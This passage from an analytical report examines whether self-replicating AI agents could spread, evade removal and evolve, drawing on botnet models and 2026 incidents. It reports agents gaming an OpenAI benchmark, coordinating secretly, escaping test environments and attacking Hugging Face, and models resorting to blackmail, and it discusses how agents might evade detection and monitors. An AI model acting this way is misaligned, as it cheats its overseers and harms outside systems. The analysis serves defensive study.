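The same kind of loss would affect slow-spreading agents much more. A population that would double every four days without losses, as in the earlier calculation for TV boxes, has a K of about 0.17 per day. If ordinary events removed each unit after a week on average, the population would take 23 days to double and would level off at about 18% of the vulnerable machines. If they removed each unit after five days on average, it would die out. A population this slow would need agents that survive restarts, or owners who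 rarely disturb their devices, which might well be the case for TV boxes.

V falls only when people patch or replace machines, which can take years. The worm Conficker began spreading in 2008, and defenders cut it off from its operators within months. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. The operators had abandoned them, national clean-up programmes had made no visible difference, and infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced Windows XP computers.

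Mirai has also lasted. Somebody published its source code in September 2016, and other people used it to build their own botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common, so no single seizure could have stopped them all. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 operators of a Mirai botnet tried to use newly discovered flaws in the programming language PHP.

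A population of agents may not leave a remnant like Conficker's. Dormant malware barely affects a computer's owner, so nobody has much reason to look for it. But an agent is gone once it loses its account or its hardware, even if the machine stays hacked for years. A surviving agent can start again, though, as Guan and colleagues found when they missed one during their accidental outbreak.

### Would AI agents be harder to remove?

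Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to change their methods and write new code as they go, so a single patch or *signature* (a recognisable trace, such as a particular piece of code) would no longer stop every copy. Signatures would also be harder to find and would go out of date sooner. Agents could operate with little or no central control, leaving police without a command server to seize. An attack might also be divided among models from several companies, so that no single company would see enough of it to recognise it.

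Much of this is a forecast, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge how little anyone knows about the signatures and behaviour of real attacking agents. But Guan and colleagues' worm provides some experimental support for the point about single patches.

The opposing argument is that even agents with different attacks all need a model, and identical copies need the same one. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes and fitted in a single network packet. A 15 GB model is about 40 million times larger, and it keeps a machine's processor busy whenever the agent is working. An agent that uses a hosted model must send its requests to a company that can inspect them. Even malware that does little by itself can depend on a model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's cyber-response team documented in 2025. It asked a language model for its commands while it ran, so without a connection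 to that model it would have had none to carry out.

The attack tools now in use support the second argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes Google's researchers as saying that these tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable identifiers and traces in code. Google has already written rules to detect ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for security testing that criminals and spies have adopted. However, defenders can only describe the tools they have caught, so this evidence does little to rule out quieter ones. Google also expects the tools to become stealthier.

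Model traffic also stands out only where it is unusual. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that hostile agents can blend in with legitimate ones on a network. A server that sends requests to a language model all night would have looked odd in 2023 but will look normal in a company that runs hundreds of agents. Ordinary deployment could therefore help unauthorised agents hide, as well as giving them more agents to recruit.

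The disagreement seems to be about whether defenders can learn to detect the models, accounts and hardware that the agents share, instead of trying to recognise each attack. If they can, inventing new attacks won't help the agents much.

Detection can work even if it is weak at each step. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce attackers' chances. In a hypothetical attack with 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of exposing the agent, the agent goes unnoticed about 60% of the time. That falls to 36% if the chance is 2% per step, and to 8% if it is 5%. This assumes that the chances are independent, which favors defenders, because an agent that one alarm misses may well get past similar alarms.

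Among other measures, Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend *honeypots*, decoy systems with no real users, set up to attract intruders. They want new honeypots designed for agents because these would show how hostile agents behave in real conditions.

Ordinary decoys are already common. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that Censys, a security company that scans the internet, set aside more than 850,000 apparent PHP services as probable honeypots in October 2026. That is about 2% of the services that reported a PHP version. An agent that picked targets at random from those services would have an even chance of hitting a decoy within about 35 attempts. A hit gives defenders a sample to study, although it doesn't remove the population, and defenders get samples sooner when the population is larger. Honeypots should therefore make losses rise with population size, as long as the agents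 are similar enough for one sample to help against the others.

### The attacks of October and November 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Either could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. *The internet's Wuhan moment* (Azhar, 2026) reports that one researcher using AI found the flaws in a week. The security firm Wiz thought a world-class team would once have needed months.

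*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon's honeypots recorded the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes. The network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Some of this traffic was harmless. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* analysed about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws and found that the senders had labelled about a third of them as defensive.

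Owners patched quickly, but only for two days. About 4.3 million services moved to a fixed version on 22 October and as many again on the 23rd, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By the following Monday, the daily figure had dropped to about 346,000. IT-Administrator reports that 9.9 million of the 42.3 million vulnerable services Censys had seen, or 23%, were fixed by then. At 346,000 a day, fixing the remaining 32.4 million would take another three months. It would probably take longer, because about 24 million services run PHP versions that no longer get official updates.

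These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because Censys relies on the version that a service reports, and some suppliers fix old versions without changing the version number. But the figures also leave out more than half of all PHP services, because those services don't show their version.

Slow patching did not lead to mass break-ins, at least in the first week. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses that tried to exploit the flaws between 21 and 25 October. Half of them sent a single request. CrowdSec, which makes security software, knew of no confirmed break-in at that point. It explained that no public attack code worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. Google's researchers complain of large amounts of AI-written attack code that doesn't work, including hundreds of attempts for these two flaws, which defenders had to check one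 by one.

Soon afterwards, the security company Dream reported that intruders had targeted 240 firewalls in four countries and broken into 24, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. The intruders had to combine PHP2Shell with another flaw, and only about 10% of attempts succeeded even though they had prepared for that specific device. Dream suspects a Chinese link but has not named a group. It found AI tools, including Claude Code, among the attackers' software, but the exact role of AI is unclear, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*.

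Croucher reports that attackers turn a newly discovered flaw into a weapon in a median of well under 24 hours, while companies take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws. An ordinary owner who patches within a month is therefore much slower than the attackers, though speed does not guarantee that an attack succeeds. The gap determines how many vulnerable machines are left when a spreading population arrives. The PHP figures also suggest that owners respond more to alarm than to risk, since patching fell by over 90% while most services were still exposed. Owners would probably patch at this slower rate if a population did no visible damage.

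Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes the clearest case of automation. Google's researchers found a system called exploit_agent on a server that had been left open to the internet. The system used several language models to study security updates for popular web applications, work out which flaws the updates fixed, and attack sites that had not installed them. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the use of flaws "without a human in the loop".

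Somebody did set up exploit_agent, however. Help Net Security reports that a configuration file contained comments in Russian, one of which said the account keys were for a pilot of exploit_agent. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* rightly cautions that Russian comments do not reliably show where the operator is from. The server held stolen data, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google has not said how many organisations were affected, or shown that exploit_agent's own attacks produced the data.

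People also ran a larger operation earlier in the autumn, which NDTV describes. An attacker used hundreds of agents against PaperCut, a print-management program, and broke into at least 440 installations at 395 organisations, according to the security company GreyNoise. The first break-in came just under four hours after the attacker started with an empty workspace. Once the wider campaign began, it reached at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

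None of these accounts describes agents setting up further agents on the machines they broke into. The scripts on the exploit_agent server could install *webshells*, back doors that let an intruder control a web server remotely, and could delete those of rival attackers. A website with a webshell has been hacked, but it does not count as a unit. The system depended on account keys and on the hardware that ran its local models, so its operator, a provider or the police could presumably have stopped it by cutting those off.

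The traffic figures for PHP2Shell don't look like a worm's either. If newly infected machines had attacked others, the number of new attacking addresses should have kept rising while targets were plentiful. CrowdSec saw 612 new addresses on Thursday 22 October and then about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday. The largest burst came mostly from one known fleet of machines that switched to PHP2Shell for a few hours and then stopped. A small or very slow worm could still have gone unnoticed.

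In his title, Azhar compares the attacks to the start of the Covid pandemic, when, as he puts it, "something is spreading fast". The comparison fits how quickly hackers are adopting AI tools, but there is no sign that victims of these attacks pass them on to others, as people can in a pandemic. Noahpinion (2026), an even more alarmed commentary on the same weeks, attributes the hacking to countries, crime syndicates and ordinary people.

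In *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026), security researcher Jack Cable says that AI models mostly exploit kinds of weakness that defenders have understood for decades. Cable studied agents that probed government websites during testing. Replacing leaked keys, patching and limiting access still work against many of these attacks. If so, defenders already know how to lower q and raise μ, and the harder problem is getting millions of system owners to do it.

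The autumn's reports contain almost no measurements of μ. They record how quickly agents got in, but rarely how long they lasted or what stopped them. They are also fairly weak evidence that no agent spread by itself, because an investigator who finds a back door may not learn whether a person or an agent was using it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving agents verifiable identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure, partly because there is almost no systematic record of what agents do there now.

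## Whether copies would inherit changes and diversify

Some agents will be harder for defenders to remove than others. If the harder ones pass that trait to their copies, later generations will contain more agents like them, even if nobody plans this. This would be natural selection, which requires variation, inheritance, and differences in reproduction that depend on inherited traits.

Agents could vary without passing anything on. A thousand agents with the same weights and instructions would still behave differently, because a language model picks each token partly at random, and one agent might happen on a network where copying is easy and leave fifty copies. But those copies would have the same weights and instructions as every other agent, so the next generation would be no better at spreading than the last.

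### What a copy can inherit

Several parts of an agent can vary, and some keep their changes more reliably than others.

| Part | How copies could come to differ | What would undo the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone trains the model further, or rounds its numbers to save memory | A copy downloads the original file again |
| Choice of model | An agent installs whichever model fits the machine | A provider withdraws the model |
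| Instructions | An agent rewrites its prompt | The program restores the original prompt |
| Notes | An agent records what worked and what failed | A later agent deletes or garbles them |
| Program and tools | An agent edits its code | An automatic update overwrites the edit |

Computers copy weights exactly, so ordinary copying doesn't introduce variation. Further training changes the weights, but it usually takes more memory than running the model, which would rule it out on most hijacked devices. If a worm downloaded its weights from a public site, each copy would start with the original weights and wouldn't inherit any improvements its ancestors had made to theirs.

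Changing the model can prevent inheritance altogether. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B in the Palisade experiments, the copy did not inherit the skill that had made its parent successful, so selection could not build on that skill.

Copies are therefore most likely to inherit changes through text and code, and agents already try to edit both. Guan and colleagues gave their worm a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack, and some agents tried to remove entries from it, but the software blocked them. If an agent had succeeded and packaged the edited list with its next copy, that copy would have inherited a difference that affected how it spread.

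### How fast a better variant takes over

Suppose a population has two variants. The better one grows by 10% a round and makes up 1% of the population, while the other grows by 5% and makes up 99%. In each round, the ratio of the first to the second rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. They are equally common when

(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)^t = 1

which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 rounds. After another 99 rounds, the better variant makes up 99% of the population.

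The better variant reaches half the population in a little over three months if a round takes a day, and in nearly two years if a round takes a week. AI companies would release several generations of models in those two years, and switching to a newer model could easily matter more than the inherited difference.

The gap between the growth rates matters more than the starting share. If the better variant starts as one in 10,000 copies instead of one in 100, it takes only twice as long to reach half of all copies, 198 rounds. But if the variants grow by 10% and 9% a round, the better one needs about 500 rounds to get from one in 100 to half.

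The population also has to survive that long and have room to grow. In the first example, a population of 100 would grow to about 25,000 by round 99, and one of 10,000 would grow to 2.5 million, far more than the 133,000 copies that Anthropic thought a botnet of Kimwolf's size could hold. Selection would continue after the machines ran out, because units would still replace one another, but the growth rates in the example would no longer apply.

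A better variant that begins as a single unit could easily die out before it spreads. In the earlier example of agents working alone, which also had a growth rate of 10% a round, one founding unit had about a 76% chance of leaving no lasting descendants. The same chance applies to one improved unit, even in a thriving population, so on average about four such improvements would have to appear for one to last.

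Selection could make a shrinking population recover, which biologists call *evolutionary rescue*. Take 1,000 units, of which 990 belong to a variant that shrinks by 5% a round and 10 to a variant that grows by 5%. The total falls to a low of about 190 around round 46, when the growing variant becomes the majority. It is back at 1,000 by about round 94. Defenders who stopped watching at round 40, while the total was still falling, would have thought they were winning. This can't happen in Crawley and Tanaka's model, which keeps the mix of agents fixed. So even a correct estimate of the critical population would need updating if the mix changed.

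### Copying errors and resets

An improvement spreads only if enough copies keep it. Suppose the better variant adds 30% a round and loses 20%, while the other adds 25% and loses 20%. If a fraction u of the better variant's copies lose the improvement, that variant grows by

0.30(1 − u) − 0.20

This exceeds the other variant's 5% only if u is below one in six. Above that limit, which biologists call an *error threshold*, the improvement fades from the population even though it helps every unit that has it.

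Staying under the limit is harder when an advantage depends on many details. If it needs all of ten lessons and each copy has a 2% chance of losing each one, about 18% of copies will lose at least one, which is over the limit. An agent can avoid these errors by copying its notes as a file. It is more likely to make them when it summarises the notes to save space, which it will eventually have to do if every generation adds more.

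A central source of code can more thoroughly stop changes from accumulating. Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulated servers check one code repository every minute and install whatever is there, so a server that edited its code would rarely pass the edit on to its copies. If an operator restored all the agents to the same version even once every ten rounds, the better variant in the first example would get from 1% to 1.6% and then lose its advantage.

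But an operator could compare the agents, put the most successful version in the repository, and send it to all of them at once. Dog breeders and software developers work this way, and it's much faster than waiting 99 rounds. The agents would all be alike after each update, so the population would improve without diversifying. The population would also still have an owner whom the police could arrest.

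### Anthropic's test of inherited notes

The best evidence about inheritance so far comes from Anthropic's October 2026 study of replication on cheap devices. In one test, instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. If each of the four handovers cut the failure rate by the same proportion, each cut it by about a quarter.

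This is a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the model itself. Suppose each success adds one unit and half of all units stop in each round. At a 45% success rate, the population would shrink by 5% a round, and at 84% it would grow by 34%. If notes help this much outside the test, they could enable a small model to spread before anyone trains a better one.

Digital Trends compares the result to the ideas of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Biologists rejected this as the general explanation of evolution, but it describes the notes well, because one agent writes down what it learns and the next agent starts with it.

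The result shows inheritance but doesn't by itself show selection. A single line of agents could improve without competitors because each agent can use its predecessor's notes. To show selection, researchers would have to run many lines with different notes and let the more successful lines leave more successors. They would also need a comparison group that assigned the same number of successors to lines at random. If both groups improved equally, the accumulated notes would explain all the gain.

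How much the notes help also depends on what they contain. Notes about one kind of device would save a lot of work on identical devices but might be useless on others. Advice such as "check the available memory first" would help more widely. A test on unfamiliar hardware could show which kind of notes these are, so it would be more informative about the open internet than a sixth generation on the same task.

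Inherited conditions can also make later generations worse, which is one possible reason success fell over generations in the Palisade experiments. A wrong note, such as a claim that some approach never works, could hold back a whole line of copies.

### Changes that agents make on purpose

Most random mutations are harmful or have no effect, which is one reason biological evolution is slow. An agent could instead examine why it failed, rewrite its instructions or tools, and give the new version to its copies. It might also try several versions on different copies and keep the best. People who expect rapid evolution rely heavily on this argument, which is good but limited. Developers already use language models to improve agent programs, so an agent that revised its own program while copying itself would combine two existing abilities.

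An agent would struggle to tell which changes are improvements. Comparing two prompts poses the same statistical problem as a lab's comparison of two group sizes, and the agent might make only a few dozen attempts in its lifetime. It could notice a jump from 45% to 84%, but it would mostly be guessing about small gains, and some of its guesses would make its copies worse.

Natural selection doesn't need any agent to notice small gains, since better variants become more common anyway. But it needs a large population and a lot of time, such as the 500 rounds in the example with growth rates of 10% and 9%. So deliberate changes might produce a few big improvements quickly, but progress would then slow down unless the agents pooled their results.

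Pooling notes widely also makes agents more alike. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents left notes for others that were not their copies. A good idea in a widely shared note can reach the whole population without any agent leaving extra copies, and the notes themselves then compete for readers. Such a population could improve quickly and still contain only one kind of agent.

### Personas that move between models

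An agent's *persona* is the text that gives it a character, aims and memories. Some researchers worry more about self-copying personas than self-copying models. An agent could set up another account and copy its instructions and memories to a new agent that runs on a company's model.

A persona's files might take up 20 kilobytes, while a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 15 GB, 750,000 times as much. A persona doesn't need a GPU, and any agent that can edit text can change it. If one provider closed its account, it could move to another provider or to an open-weight model, so no single company could shut down all the copies. On this view, the conditions for evolution could be met well before any agent can steal the weights of a leading model.

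There are two main objections. First, the few companies with the most capable models could fairly easily spot near-identical instructions arriving from thousands of unrelated accounts, at least until the instructions diversified. Second, a persona that moved to an open-weight model might be too weak to keep an account or earn money, though this objection will weaken as open-weight models improve.

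It also isn't clear how much of a persona would survive a change of model. Two models can behave quite differently when given the same instructions, and one may refuse to follow them at all. An aim that depends on one model's tendencies could disappear when another model uses the same file. The copy would then inherit the text without the behaviour that selection acts on.

The nearest experiments show that text can spread between AI assistants through forwarded messages, but such a message may leave the recipient's aims unchanged. A researcher could test personas more directly by passing one through several models on a sealed system and measuring which of its aims remained.

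People can spread personas too. If users like an agent's character, they may share its files and run copies themselves, as they did with variants of LLaMA in 2023. Those personas would evolve to please people. This could be unhealthy for some users, but someone would have chosen to run each copy and could stop it.

### Habits that pass into later models

Agents' habits could also pass into the weights of future models. Agents publish text and code, companies collect some of it as training data, and the next model may learn habits from it. Companies also use *distillation*, in which they train one model on the output of another. Neither route requires an agent to copy itself.

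The experiments in *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* suggest that some habits pass on this way much more easily than others. A depressive style of writing passed from Google's Gemma to a Qwen model trained on its output. The paper presents evidence against one possible explanation, that Qwen had come to identify itself as Gemma and imitated the gloominess it had already learned to associate with that model.

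Blackmail did not pass from one model to another in one attempt. Gemma-4-31B resorted to it nearly every time in one version of a fictional scenario that Anthropic designed. After training on Gemma's transcripts, Qwen3.5-9B did so in 0% to 1% of 90 trials per condition. A single blackmail in 90 trials is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 6%, which is still far below Gemma's. Style may pass on easily because it appears in nearly every sentence, while a decision to blackmail depends on a particular situation. One negative result can't settle this, since more examples or a bigger student model might change it.

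A habit could evolve through this route only if it became more common with each round of training. Suppose 1% of a new model's training text shows the habit. The habit will spread if agents using that model show it in 2% of the text that companies collect to train the next one, and fade if they show it in only 0.5%. Developers can also filter the data or train the habit away afterwards.

This route is slow, because companies take months to train major new models, while a replicating agent might make a copy in an hour. But it would reach far more agents, because a habit that gets into a popular model would appear in every agent that uses the model, including agents that have never come into contact with a spreading population. They would all acquire the habit together, so it would not immediately make them more diverse.

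### One kind of agent or many

Even with reliable inheritance, selection can reduce variety. The ecologist David Tilman showed that when species compete for a single limiting resource, the one that can survive on the least drives out the others. The model of infected machines from the discussion of botnets gives the same result. An infection in that model stops growing when the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected falls to μ/K, the loss rate divided by the rate of spread, so the infection with the lowest μ/K drives out the others.

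In a hypothetical example, a noisy type of agent tries to copy itself ten times a day and lasts three days on average, while a quiet type tries once a day and lasts 60 days on average. Both succeed in 5% of attempts while every vulnerable machine is unoccupied.

| Type | Added per unit per day | Lost per unit per day | Early growth per day | Share of machines free when growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
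| Noisy | 0.50 | 0.33 | 17% | 67% |
| Quiet | 0.05 | 0.017 | 3% | 33% |

The noisy type takes over first because it grows five times as fast. It stops growing once only 67% of the vulnerable machines are free, but the quiet type can still spread. As the quiet type takes more machines, the noisy type loses units faster than it adds them and eventually dies out, leaving only the quiet type.

Several types of agent can coexist if they use different resources. One might run on TV boxes, another on gaming computers and a third through accounts accessed with stolen keys. Others might earn money, and perhaps split further into agents that sell software, agents that take freelance work and agents that cheat the other two. Specialization of this kind is the most plausible route to something like the Cambrian explosion, because each new activity would create openings for agents that supply it, imitate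 it or exploit it.

The flexibility of agents works against diversification. An animal can't turn its fins into legs when it reaches land, so its descendants have to evolve them, whereas an agent can read about an unfamiliar device and write new code for it. One small model already handled most of the hardware in Zhou and Freeman's tests. If one agent can use nearly every resource, there is less need for specialised descendants. Specialists might still have an advantage where memory is limited, because short instructions for one device leave more room for the work itself.

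Researchers would also need to decide what counts as a new kind of agent. Ten thousand agents with slightly different notes would vary, but if they all broke into the same devices by similar means, they would be more like strains of one virus than like animals as different as molluscs and arthropods.

### Would diversification make agents more dangerous?

Variety makes a population harder to remove. If there are ten equally common types and a detection rule catches only one, 90% of the agents remain. Also, if defenders remove only the agents they can recognise, the population will gradually fill up with those they can't, much as bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

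Selection would favour whatever leaves more copies, which need not be attacking people or pursuing ambitious plans. Causing damage often leaves fewer copies, because it attracts attention and uses up resources. Suppose a criminal releases agents that spend half their effort stealing data, and a copying error makes one line stop stealing. If that line's growth rate doubles from 5% to 10% a round, it will go from 1% of the population to half in the same 99 rounds as before, and its share will keep growing until nearly all the agents only spread.

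Those agents would be less harmful, but they would still occupy other people's machines and run up the owners' bills, and the survivors might be very good at going unnoticed. The quiet type in the example does less damage per day than the noisy one, but it lasts 20 times as long and can hold twice as many machines. Someone could also give the agents a harmful task later.

Selection could also weaken cooperation between agents. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, every unit benefits equally from a joint success. An agent that did none of the shared work would save computing power and might last longer on its budget, so its copies could become more common. In their main example, the threshold is 463 units. If 38 units in a population of 500 stopped contributing, only 462 would be doing useful work, and the population would begin to shrink. The threshold is too uncertain for the exact number to mean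 much, but a population that depends on cooperation is vulnerable to freeloaders. Near-identical copies may be better at avoiding this, like the cells of one body, so diversification could remove some of their protection.

The argument for benign evolution is strongest where people control which agents keep running. Customers drop agents that cheat them, companies stop paying for agents that waste money, and providers close accounts that cause trouble. If agents can earn more by honest work than by stealing, honest agents could also outgrow the others without anyone choosing them individually. But these pressures favor agents that look useful to the people paying, so where customers can't check the work, an agent that fakes it cheaply could beat one that does it properly.

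## What the incidents of 2026 show

In the replication experiments, researchers told agents to copy themselves or gave them an easy way to do it. The incidents of 2026 are messier, but they show what agents did on real networks when nobody had asked them to spread. The same questions apply to each: who launched the agents, whether they added units, whether they cooperated, whether later agents inherited anything, and what ended the activity.

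### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that looks much like Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. It relied on the popularity of OpenClaw, which can give an agent access to everything on its owner's computer. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* reports that the site gained millions of "users".

Far fewer accounts visibly post. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, covers 17 days on the site. TechIntelPro reports that the study sampled 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts, an average of fewer than six each. The sample may leave out agents that only read or commented, and it includes any accounts whose owners wrote the posts themselves, so 39,500 is only a rough guide to the number of active agents.

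People launched these agents and mostly brought them to Moltbook. According to BGR, Moltbook's founder, Schlicht, said a bot would most likely hear about the site from its owner. The homepage gave visitors a prompt for sending their agent there, and they then claimed the agent's account through X. The rush of new accounts therefore came from people deploying agents and did not require any agent to start another.

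It's hard to tell how much of the content the agents came up with themselves. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, began collecting data four days after the launch and identified the most prolific manipulators. "They were instructed to have this behaviour," says Riegler, one of the researchers, in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*. According to PC Gamer, Moltbook had also left every agent's secret keys exposed, so until it fixed this, anyone who found the keys could presumably have posted as any agent. Willison, quoted in Futurism, called most of the content "complete slop" and said the bots were acting out science fiction from their training data, though he also called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet.

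Astral Codex Ten asks whether any of this activity had effects outside Moltbook, such as whether agents that start a religion forbidding tool use on the Sabbath then stop using tools in their ordinary work. One agent claimed to have built a private platform where agents could talk without humans watching, but the site seemed to be empty when Gizmodo looked at it. In other posts, agents discussed how it felt to move from Claude to Kimi, a model from another company. These posts can't show whether a persona's aims survive such a move, because an agent can write about a change of identity without having had one.

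According to TechIntelPro, *When Agents Talk* classed 18% of the posts that agents encountered on Moltbook as toxic, manipulative or malicious. It also found two coordinated campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts a minute, compared with an average of about nine a minute over the 17 days. Some of the malicious posts urged agents to give away login details or install untrusted add-ons, and an agent that obeyed might have become part of a botnet. Moltbook therefore showed that people will try to recruit other people's agents, but the 18% figure counts posts, so it doesn't show how often they succeed.

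In *Import AI 443*, Clark compares Moltbook to the Wright brothers' first flights. Earlier demonstrations involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands in a messy, real setting. He also asks how agents might use such a site to influence new arrivals and coordinate on a large scale. Within six months, agents at OpenAI had done both on message boards that nobody had built for them.

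### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that each require an agent to use a particular software flaw to get a hidden piece of text. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For it, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

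OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages in a shared internal system for installing software, and asked there for ideas. Other agents found the message and answered.

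By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the tests were scored.

#### Recruits from OpenAI's own batches

At first, use of the board spread like an epidemic. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, so the number had doubled about every half hour. Over the next three hours it rose only to 76, a doubling time of nearly six hours. Many more agents joined after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. The agents could persuade one another to take part, but they depended on OpenAI to launch new agents.

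Crawley and Tanaka count recruits as new units, so by their definition the population grew from one agent to hundreds. But OpenAI had started every recruit and was paying to run it, and the recruits added no computing power from outside the company. In METR's day-by-day account of the attack, no agent sets up another on a captured machine. The agents came closest when they took over a testing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. They used it to run code and reach the internet.

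Recruitment was very easy among agents already in contact. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Open-weight models in the Palisade and worm experiments succeeded far less often when they tried to add a copy. But OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents, and if that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. Most of the others probably never saw the board. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, and many had the same problem to solve, so agents belonging to thousands of different owners might be much harder to recruit.

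#### What cooperation achieved

The agents divided up the work, gave each other assignments and developed rules for who could change shared files. One coordinator issued roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

Discoveries also spread quickly. One agent found working Hugging Face login details on 10 July and, early the next morning, a way to read data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing to join in. By the afternoon, one of them could run its own code on a Hugging Face server. This fits Crawley and Tanaka's assumption that one success can let every unit in, at least for access to data.

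Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. This fits the earlier suggestion that near-identical copies may be better at avoiding freeloaders. But agents that acted as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, who had less to lose. And the agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, after estimating that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit.

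METR thinks the group of agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. But METR also found conflicts and confusion within the group. For example, one agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody answered.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. They didn't submit it because they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and check how they had obtained it. That belief was the group's biggest mistake. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, so any agent could have got full marks straight away. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the supposed check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

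Here the agents' similarity worked against them, because they had relied on the same paper about the benchmark and drawn the same wrong conclusion, which more discussion did not correct. They may have gained something by cooperating, but nobody can estimate β from this case because OpenAI did not run the same test with ten or a hundred agents for comparison.

#### Inheritance without offspring

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent used the file to see which work it could skip, then coordinated hundreds of other agents. It acted like the founder's successor, although it was OpenAI that had launched it.

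Useful habits spread in a similar way. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox for messages from other agents, but none used it. About five hours later, a second agent seems to have had the same idea independently. Other agents adopted its version, and one that explicitly copied the idea ended up with 124 entries in its mailbox. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began to sign messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures too.

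These conventions varied, passed to later agents, and became more or less common. This was arguably some selection among conventions, but not among agents, because an agent with a popular mailbox did not leave more copies of itself.

The board's history before July suggests that agents also inherited the habit of leaving messages. Agents had used the same software system for messages in June. OpenAI replaced the system on 6 July, which erased everything they had written, but new agents were leaving messages again within about a day of the restart. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that, according to OpenAI, this kind of behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack. Since the habit survived the loss of the notes, it must have come from the models, from the situation OpenAI put them in, or from both. Deleting the agents' notes would therefore remove what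 they had learned about a particular target, but not their readiness to start again.

#### How it ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by then or soon afterwards. METR suspects an outside process killed them but does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

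OpenAI does not seem to have ended the attack on purpose. It discovered on 19 July what had happened, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and was told they had already been cancelled, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). In the meantime, agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

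Every agent in the attack needed OpenAI's computers for every step, so the company could have stopped them all at any time if it had been watching. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that models were breaking out of their testing environments. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' reasoning, were not running during the tests. OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, and its technical report claims that the safeguards it uses for released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Both claims are hypothetical and come from the company that made the mistake, but it's plausible that such visible activity would have set off an alarm.

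Any population of agents on a single provider risks a sudden stop like the one on 12 July. But for days before that, nobody removed these agents, even though they were filling a company system with messages about cheating.

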